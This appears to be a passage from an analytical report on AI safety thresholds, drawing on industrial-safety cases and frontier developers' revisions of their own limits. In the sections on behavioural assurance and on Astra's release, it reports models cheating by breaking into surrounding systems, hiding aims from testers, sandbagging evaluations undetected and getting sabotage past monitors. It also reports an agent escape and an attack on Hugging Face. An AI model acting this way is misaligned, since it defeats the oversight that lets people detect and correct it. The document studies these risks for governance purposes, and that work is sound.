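Some developers deal with this by asking only how much risk a new model adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total rises without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk can be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every release passed the test. A fixed baseline prevents this. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry compares the help a model gives with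 the help available from 2021 tools.

### What tests of behaviour can't verify

Most of these tests check whether a model has an ability, but regulators may also want evidence that it lacks something, such as a hidden aim of its own. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that observing a model's behaviour can't provide this evidence. A model that conceals an aim during testing produces the same record as a model that never had one, so repeating the tests won't distinguish them.

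They compared the kind of evidence that laws and guidelines seem to assume with the access that independent evaluators get. The two did not fully match in any of the seven cases they examined most closely. California's SB 53 had one of the widest gaps. They think verifying claims about catastrophic capability under that law would require more access to the models' internals than outside evaluators can routinely get.

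They propose letting evaluators examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. They cite research on probes, simple statistical tools that look for patterns in that activity, which caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They concede that such methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone, and these error rates support that view. If 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. A probe would catch at least 95 of these but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. It could help people decide which responses to examine, but it couldn't certify that a model is honest.

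Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims about severe dangers. They accept that behavioural tests can show a model has an ability, and can often support narrower claims about bias or reliability. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached Critical is therefore well supported. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 is weaker, because it is a claim that an ability is absent.

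Seth and Sankarapu may also overstate what the laws require, and they acknowledge that their comparison involves judgement about what evaluators should be able to obtain. SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework but doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden aims, though the public might still want such proof.

Regulators in other fields accept a limit on how often something goes wrong rather than requiring proof that it never will. After 1,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate under the same conditions is below about 0.3%. OpenAI ran a similar kind of test after the Hugging Face attack, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. The test can clearly detect bad behaviour, but Astra's result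 applies only to similar situations, and a model hiding its aims would make sure to pass.

A developer doesn't have to rely on a model having good aims if it can show that the model couldn't act on bad aims without getting caught. Testers can measure a model's ability to evade detection, just as they measure its other abilities. But this argument gets weaker as models improve. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks and at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

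### A blurred boundary or none

The uncertainty in these measurements could mean that nobody can show a boundary at all, or only that the boundary is blurred. These two possibilities call for different strategies.

Nobody can yet show where the boundary of unacceptable risk lies for hidden aims. Managers can't base decisions on a measurement that would look the same on either side of it, and a precise-looking threshold could do harm by giving people false confidence, as the 350-foot rule did at Texas City. Laws that let developers set their own limits don't help much either, because the regulator has no better way than the developer to tell whether a limit is right. The case for firm rules is strongest for this kind of risk, because a company can keep powerful agents away from critical systems, require a person to approve dangerous actions, or decline to deploy a model without knowing what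 the model's aims are.

Developers can show approximately where the boundary lies for dangerous abilities. The uncertainty is smallest for cyberattacks, where testers can watch a model break into real software. It is much larger for biological weapons, where they have to infer the danger from related tasks and expert opinion. An approximate boundary still helps someone decide whether to release a model. In the example of the 100 tasks, a manager who saw a range of 33.5% to 52.5% beside the 50% threshold would know more than one who saw only a score of 38%.

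When the range includes the threshold, measurement can't settle what the manager should do. The manager needs a rule, written in advance, for whether to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic was unsure whether its model had crossed CB-1 and treated it as if it had. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, but still applied stricter safeguards than it had used for weaker models. A law could require all developers to act as soon as they can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold.

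Such a rule would sometimes impose safeguards on models that don't need them, and part of the burden would fall on legitimate researchers. But it would give developers a reason to measure better. The developer in the example would have to add safeguards after testing its model on 100 tasks. If it tested the model on 400 tasks and the model again solved 38%, it could show that the model was still below the threshold, provided the regulator accepted its 5-point allowance.

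## Whether visible limits hold under pressure: experiments and other industries

A manager who knows that a model may have crossed a threshold might still release it because a rival is about to release something similar. Rasmussen's strategy works only if people who can see the boundary stay inside it. Economists have since tested part of this assumption with games played for real money. The histories of anti-lock brakes, the space shuttle and American nuclear plants show how people have treated known limits on the job.

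### Games with a shared threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the players. Each player got €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. A player could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15.

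In the simplest version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If each player bought 15 chips for a total of €6, each went home with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each went home with €16. The players announced a nonbinding target for the group and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then bought chips in a single round. Eight of the ten groups reached 150. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

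All ten groups avoided the loss when its size was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. But when a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips, cooperation collapsed. The average group bought 77 chips, too few to escape the loss even at the lowest possible threshold. Players proposed higher targets than before, yet 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

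The players had a good reason to hold back when they didn't know the exact threshold. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and everyone else has bought 15, a player who skips the fifteenth chip, which costs €1, saves 95 cents after losing the 5-cent payment but triggers a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, skipping one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. With the 5-cent payment, the chip is therefore worth 20 cents to the player who pays €1 for it, but €2 to the group of ten.

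If the range of possible thresholds is narrower, each chip makes more difference. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how narrow it must be before the last chip pays for itself:

€15 ÷ (€1 − €0.05) = 15.8 chips

They then compared ranges on either side of this line.

| Possible thresholds | Value of the last €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
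|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With thresholds from 145 to 155, the six groups that didn't reach complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. With thresholds from 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and don't count as a second test.

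Cooperation therefore failed once the threshold could lie about 7% above or below its expected value. That percentage depends on the stakes. If the loss had been €30 instead of €15, the range could have been twice as wide. A company that would bear only a small part of a disaster's damage needs a more precise threshold for caution to be in its interest.

Nobody can locate the boundary of unacceptable AI risk to within 7%. The estimates in the earlier example of biological misuse differed by a factor of 1,000. The students also knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, while no developer knows the odds for AI risk. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes a separate experiment in which uncertainty about the threshold did particularly severe harm when players also didn't know the odds.

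Better measurement might come too late to restore cooperation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had groups of six play a similar game over ten rounds. The threshold could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning helped, and it didn't reliably prevent the catastrophe.

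These games are good evidence that precision matters, because the researchers predicted where cooperation would fail and it failed there. But the players were anonymous and equally rich, and they gained nothing by beating one another. Frontier developers deal with each other for years, which may make promises easier to enforce, but they also compete for customers, so they lose more by holding back. The games also provide little evidence about a limit that one company can keep by itself. They are more relevant where several parties draw on the same safety margin, as the departments of the Zeebrugge ferry company did.

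### A race with the risk on the screen

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested people who did have something to gain by getting ahead. Researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

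Unsafe moves raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The screen showed players their accumulated risk throughout.

Players often chose Unsafe anyway, even in the 90% version. An invented race of nine rounds shows the temptation. Two players who always choose Safe tie, and each gets 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins 110.4 points, with a 10% chance of losing them all:

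110.4 × 0.9 = 99.4 points on average

A player who understood the risk perfectly would still have reason to take some of it if the rival kept playing Safe. The rival has the same reason, and once each has made an Unsafe move, neither is ahead and both face more risk.

The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A separate measure of each person's appetite for risk didn't predict the choices either. The result in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis after these predictions failed.

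In that analysis, the rival's last move mattered most. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Falling behind had a weaker effect. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). The data are therefore stronger evidence that people respond to a rival's unsafe moves than that falling behind makes them reckless.

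The experiment had 338 participants in its main analysis, none of whom answered to a board or faced legal penalties. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas frontier AI is a public concern because its risks can harm others. Players could watch their risk rise, but nothing marked the point at which it became unacceptable. The result suggests that, without a marked limit, showing people their risk accurately may do little to restrain them if they still profit from taking more.

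*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a theoretical model of two rival states developing superintelligence, describes a harsher version of this problem. Each state weighs the harm of losing control of the technology against the harm of being overtaken. If both fear being overtaken more, they race, even though they accept that the race will probably end in ruin. Showing them the boundary more clearly wouldn't help unless it changed how they weighed those harms. If each prefers to pause as long as the other does, they need a way to trust each other, and evidence that both have stayed inside an agreed limit could help them do so.

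### A simulation of drift

Unlike the players in these games, real organisations can change the limit, and a simulation can follow what happens over many years when they do. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) extends an earlier simulation of Rasmussen's diagram and applies it to a shipping company with managers ashore and crews at sea.

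The model places the company's normal practice on a single scale, where higher means safer. Safety pressure pushes practice up and efficiency pressure pushes it down. An accident happens at a boundary near the bottom of the scale. The company's own limit, the marginal boundary that Cook and Rasmussen described, is some way above that. Excursions are crews' occasional, temporary departures from normal practice.

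If an excursion passes the company's own limit, safety pressure immediately rises and pushes practice back up. But if no accident follows, the company also treats the excursion as acceptable and lowers its limit. Practice now looks safer relative to the limit, so safety pressure weakens and practice sinks. Once the company has operated more cheaply without an accident, managers also expect it to keep doing so, and the pressure for savings grows.

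The earlier simulation had treated workload and efficiency as one limit. Nizar and colleagues separated them because a shipping company may save money by sailing without a third mate, which leaves the rest of the crew with more work and less rest. The crew then takes shortcuts, and often doesn't tell the managers ashore. In the model, this makes excursions larger and brings the company closer to an accident.

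The researchers ran two versions of the simulation 100 times each. In one, managers knew about only part of the crew's excursions. In the other, they saw all of them and adjusted the pressures accordingly. Over ten simulated years, the company averaged 8.6 accidents in the first version and 5.0 in the second, or 42% fewer.

Better information slowed the drift but didn't stop it. The well-informed company averaged 0.26 accidents in the first year and 0.50 a year over ten years. Its managers could see what crews were doing, but they didn't know where the accident boundary lay, and they could still lower their limit after a lucky escape.

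Nizar and colleagues based the model's values on theory and assumption rather than measurements from ships. They also assumed that managers who saw more would act on it, so the size of the improvement partly results from how they built the model. The simulation does show that Rasmussen's account is internally consistent when written as a set of feedbacks, and that accurate reports of practice could be useful to a company that hasn't yet located its boundary.

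### Drivers who used up the gain

One of Rasmussen's examples of people using up a wider margin was anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and colleagues studied a Munich taxi fleet in which only some cabs had these brakes. The cabs with anti-lock brakes did not have fewer accidents overall. Observers who rode in the taxis found that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

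The Munich drivers had apparently offset the extra safety by changing how they drove. But people may not always offset all of it. In 2009 the US road safety agency estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced passenger car crashes by about 6%, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes.

Some psychologists explain this kind of adaptation by "risk homeostasis", the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at a constant level. Rasmussen thought drivers responded to how the car handled, and doubted that they responded to anything as abstract as risk. In his view, they drove as close to losing control as the handling allowed. A driver who can feel the tyres begin to slip has a visible boundary in Rasmussen's sense, and can practise near it.

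On this reading of the taxi study, a visible boundary may let people work faster without changing the number of accidents. That may suit a taxi firm, but the public would have less reason to welcome it if a frontier developer improved its filters and then used the extra margin of safety to release a more dangerous model. A regulator who wanted to keep the safety gain would have to tighten the limit as safeguards improved.

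### How NASA moved a known limit

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had followed procedure as they moved the limit on acceptable O-ring damage. They had recorded the damage, analysed it and discussed it in formal reviews. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers under pressure had knowingly broken safety rules.

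The O-rings were rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, with a second ring behind the first as a backup. In the original design, hot gas was never supposed to damage them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings. This was a failure by the design's standard, but the joint had held. Engineers ran tests and calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. They concluded that erosion was an acceptable risk within the range they had tested.

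Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers found reasons to accept it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers took each ring that survived with erosion as evidence that erosion was safe, the same feedback that lowers the company's limit in the shipping simulation. In 1985, after gas had burned through a primary ring in one joint, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before each flight. Everyone involved could see this limit, but the people it was meant to stop had the authority to waive it.

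On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended not flying below 53°F. That was the temperature of the coldest previous launch, after which they had found serious damage. NASA managers asked for proof that cold was the cause, since gas had also leaked past a booster seal on a much warmer day. The engineers couldn't provide it, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle took off the next morning, 28 January 1986, at about 36°F. All seven crew members died.

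Better use of the existing data would have made the engineers' case much stronger. In their discussion they had compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and seen no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the undamaged flights, and found damage on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every launch below that temperature.

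Challenger therefore fits neither side of the argument about visible boundaries well. NASA had defined limits and monitored them carefully, and the crew still died. But the erosion limit reflected how much damage earlier flights had survived, while the danger that morning depended on temperature, and nobody had established the temperature below which a launch was unsafe. The case is stronger evidence against letting an organisation revise its own limit after each success than against finding the boundary and showing it to people.

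### Coloured bands for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took much of this discretion away from the companies it regulates. In 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which assigns each measurement of a plant's performance one of four colours. The NRC decided in advance how it would respond to each colour.

One indicator counts unplanned "scrams", in which a reactor shuts down suddenly because of a fault or an operator's decision. It covers the previous four quarters and adjusts for how long the reactor was running. If a plant had four scrams in 8,000 hours of operation, its score would be:

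4 ÷ 8,000 × 7,000 = 3.5 scrams per 7,000 hours

| Colour | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours | Main response to a single reading |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Routine inspections |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | An extra inspection of the cause and the company's correction |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | A broader inspection that also looks for the same weakness elsewhere |
| Red | More than 25 | An extensive inspection of the whole plant, with possible orders from the NRC |

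The plant in the example would be rated White. Its managers could work that out on the day of the fourth scram, before the NRC published the result. They would also know how the inspectors were likely to respond, and that several poor readings together would bring a stronger response. If the NRC judges a plant's overall performance unacceptable, the company can't run it until the agency agrees.

The NRC set the threshold between Green and White to identify plants that were doing unusually badly by the standards of the 1990s. It based the higher thresholds on estimates of how much the risk of damage to the reactor core would rise. To reach Red, a plant would have to scram about once every 12 days of operation. In practice, the company or the NRC would step in long before then, so the White threshold, which gives early warning, is more useful than the Red one.

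Critics object that nearly every reading is Green. In a 2006 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that less than 1% of more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005 were not Green. An indicator that almost never changes colour does little to help managers notice drift. Managers may also take a Green reading as reassurance about dangers the indicator doesn't measure.

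That happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the coolant. The plant's indicators had been Green, because none of them measured corrosion there.

Defenders of the process reply that Green is the result it aims for. If companies know that a fourth scram will bring inspectors, they have a reason to prevent it, and a limit that works will rarely be crossed. The indicators are also only part of the evidence. NRC inspectors work at every plant, and the agency assigns the same four colours to the problems they find. The GAO reported that more than three-quarters of American plants had received extra oversight at some point during those five years, which suggests that the system does react.

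The reply is convincing about the process as a whole but less so about the indicators. A Green reading could mean that a plant is safe, that the threshold is too generous, or that staff have learned to manage the number. Some people in the industry worried that counting manual scrams would make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor when they should. The NRC can tell these explanations apart only by inspecting the plant, and even resident inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse until it was nearly too late.

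A comparable indicator for frontier AI might count how often a company's agents get past a restriction per million tasks, and a rate above a set threshold would trigger an outside investigation. Regulators could set the first threshold by comparing companies, as the NRC compared plants, without knowing how close any of them was to a catastrophe. They would need someone to check the count, because a company could lower it just by looking less carefully.

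### What makes a limit hold

The threshold games suggest that fear of a danger restrains people only when they know fairly precisely where it begins. We are unlikely to know that about frontier AI soon. But a government can set a clear threshold of its own, even when the danger's threshold is uncertain. In the game with thresholds from 100 to 200, an expensive chip cost €1 but was worth only 20 cents to its buyer. A guaranteed fine of more than 80 cents for each missing chip would have made it worth buying, even for players who didn't know where the wheel would stop.

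Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that stay outside, which gives them a reason to join even if no one can locate a tipping point. For frontier AI, a law could set a threshold at the cautious end of the uncertain range and penalise any company that crossed it without the required safeguards. The penalty would have to exceed what the company expected to gain by crossing. Politicians could still move this threshold, unlike a natural one, and companies would have good reason to ask them to.

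Knowing exactly where a threshold lies doesn't help much if people learn too late that they have passed it. Quick feedback lets a taxi driver correct a skid and a plant manager act after the third scram. But quick feedback isn't enough by itself. NASA examined its boosters after every flight and still drew the wrong conclusion, because it treated each safe return as evidence about the safety margin. In the race experiment, players often increased their risk even though they had instant, accurate information about it.

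The nuclear plants faced an outside party that could stop them, while NASA and the players in that experiment did not. This comparison can't prove that outside enforcement made the difference, since nuclear plants also have more stable technology and decades of operating data. None of the experiments included an enforcer, so the evidence for outside enforcement comes only from real-world cases. But enforcement addresses a failure that better measurement doesn't, in which people see and understand the limit but have a good reason of their own to cross it.

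An outside party needs the power to act before the harm is certain. The Thiokol engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, and they couldn't. If the rule had required NASA to prove that the seals would work at 36°F, the same uncertainty would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

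## What AI developers have done with the limits they published

NASA kept accepting more O-ring damage as its shuttles kept coming back. Frontier developers have faced a similar choice as their models have begun to reach limits the developers set for themselves. Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

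A developer can have good reasons to move a limit. Research may show that it was in the wrong place, or testers may find that they can't measure it. Moving a limit because a model is about to reach it is more worrying, since that is when the limit is supposed to work.

### What became of the promises to pause

The strictest limit a developer can set is a point at which it will stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety measures fall behind its models. In its first framework, OpenAI rated the risk that remained after safeguards. It would release a model only if that risk was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if it was "high" or lower. Google promised to pause work or take other precautions, such as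 more precise tests.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original promise | Pause training if safety measures fall behind (2023) | Stop developing a model still rated Critical after safeguards (2023) | Pause or take other precautions (2024) |
| Later position | No commitment to pause (2026) | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards (2025) | Conditions for halting remain (2025) |
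| If rivals are less careful | Some safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry | OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards, on conditions | Google's adoption of its measures may depend on what others adopt |

In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies it surveyed, including all three of these. Anthropic dropped its commitment less than three months later.

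### OpenAI's revision of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped rating models with their safeguards in place. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it rates what a model can do, and then an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called its earlier practice of repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The change reflected a better understanding of what those tests can show, since a model that refuses to help in a test may still help an attacker who finds the right wording.

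However, under the old rule, safeguards were sufficient if the remaining risk was medium or lower. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for sufficiently minimising a risk. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. It therefore thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

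OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it made this change largely because it couldn't measure the risk.

The revision removed persuasion. The framework covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit. Five months later, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. Both companies had access to much of the same research, so the science alone can't explain why they made opposite choices.

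Google has also changed how it defines some thresholds. In 2024, one threshold was a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The equivalent in version 3.0, as quoted by METR, is a model that could help people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". The new definition is closer to the risk boundary because it is based on harm rather than ability, but it is harder to test because somebody has to estimate how many people would try and how often they would succeed.

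### When a rival moves first

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company weaken its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

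Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable model with filters that stop 90%. If success against one set of filters is independent of success against the other, an attacker who tries both models has this chance of getting past at least one:

1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 10.9%

OpenAI could relax its filters until they stopped only 91% and still be more protective than its rival. The attacker's chance would then be:

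1 − (0.91 × 0.90) = 18.1%

The attacker's chance has risen by about two thirds, so the change should fail the condition about overall risk. The best argument for the clause is that if the rival had no filters, OpenAI's would not stop an attacker who could use either model. But the company that wants to relax its filters also decides which of these situations applies.

OpenAI didn't invoke this clause in its public accounts of the later release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical. Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are good enough.

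Google was less specific in its February 2025 version, warning that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy had long contained a similar warning, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the policy's latest rewrite. OpenAI's provision is unusual among these in requiring the company to remain safer than the competitor it is responding to.

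### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 is good evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having concluded that the model had crossed the threshold.

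The company added classifiers that checked conversations as they happened and blocked a narrow range of material related to such weapons. It also strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Staff acted on a limit set in advance, without a disaster forcing them to, and added these costly precautions before they knew whether the model needed them, much as Rasmussen had hoped people would.

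However, Anthropic had narrowed the same limit eight days earlier, changing the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who also criticised safety cases, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. The change left most of the new protections in place, but it is the clearest case of a company changing a limit as a model was about to reach it.

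OpenAI also used a threshold to prepare. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests and working with outside experts.

### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The company had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the new version dropped this promise and turned some safeguards, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

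Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued that falling behind less careful rivals would be bad for safety.

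Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. The person who led the rewrite replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if the promise had always depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have written that into the policy from the beginning.

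The critic is right about the pause. Anthropic had learned that keeping its promise might be expensive, not that it had set the limit in the wrong place. Measurement problems may have contributed, since the company still struggles to tell whether its models have crossed its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. But that uncertainty gives it more reason to be ready to stop.

Anthropic's revision weakened a promise about future models, but GovAI notes in the company's favour that it did not lower any safeguard already in use. Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports, which assess overall risk and not just individual models, and a non-binding roadmap of planned safety work.

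Anthropic has since redefined its higher threshold for weapons. The version METR surveyed concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. The current threshold, CB-2, concerns whether a model can do the job of one of the world's few leading specialists. This change may have made the limit easier to measure, because testers can compare a model with experts more easily than with a government's weapons programme. Anthropic's results for CB-2 are still hard to interpret, however.

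### Astra reaches OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI's framework faced a harder test in August 2026, when Astra approached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". The safeguards also had to sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm both during development and after release.

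The framework listed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It continued only the work on Astra that met stricter security controls and paused the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

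Whether this satisfied the requirement to halt depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its doubts about Astra, so it could argue that it had already specified what it needed and could continue. On a stricter reading, the company had to define a Critical standard first and then show that its controls met it.

Both the threshold and the earlier attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July changed what the company's staff did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lets readers separate some of the effects. After the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually resumed doing so. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept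 its largest planned run on hold for longer.

Because Astra might be rated Critical, OpenAI restricted it further. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of the model with tools, not just training and evaluation, and required its strictest security for work on the model. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept this extra computing if it saw its threshold as a formality.

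OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical.

### What stood between Astra and its users

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking systems on its own. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often, and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts OpenAI considered high risk. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access through a programme for people defending computer systems.

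OpenAI also monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop a task that looked unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the document also reports signs that Astra was harder to monitor. It was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

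So OpenAI released its most dangerous model with a second line of defence, monitoring, that the model was better able to evade. The company answered that Astra would seldom try, because these failures came largely from tests in which people had instructed it to evade monitoring. That may be true, but then the two defences weren't independent in the way Rasmussen's layered systems are supposed to be. The monitoring would be weakest if the evidence of good behaviour were wrong.

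Outsiders can't tell whether the remaining risk was low enough, because the framework sets no figure for "sufficiently". The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. As at NASA before the Challenger disaster, the people running the programme can decide that they have met their own limit, although at OpenAI a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it.

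*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was working on the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### A rewrite that began with the practices

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was revising the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the decision to the attack and Astra's possible Critical rating. OpenAI said it wanted the revised framework to cover training and deployment together, and to reflect what future models could do and where they would operate.

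The framework's 2025 version already required safeguards during development at the Critical level, but OpenAI was not monitoring all of its training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company left the model that escaped unmonitored because it had underestimated it. OpenAI responded by isolating risky work more strictly, testing its defences continuously and monitoring far more of its models' activity.

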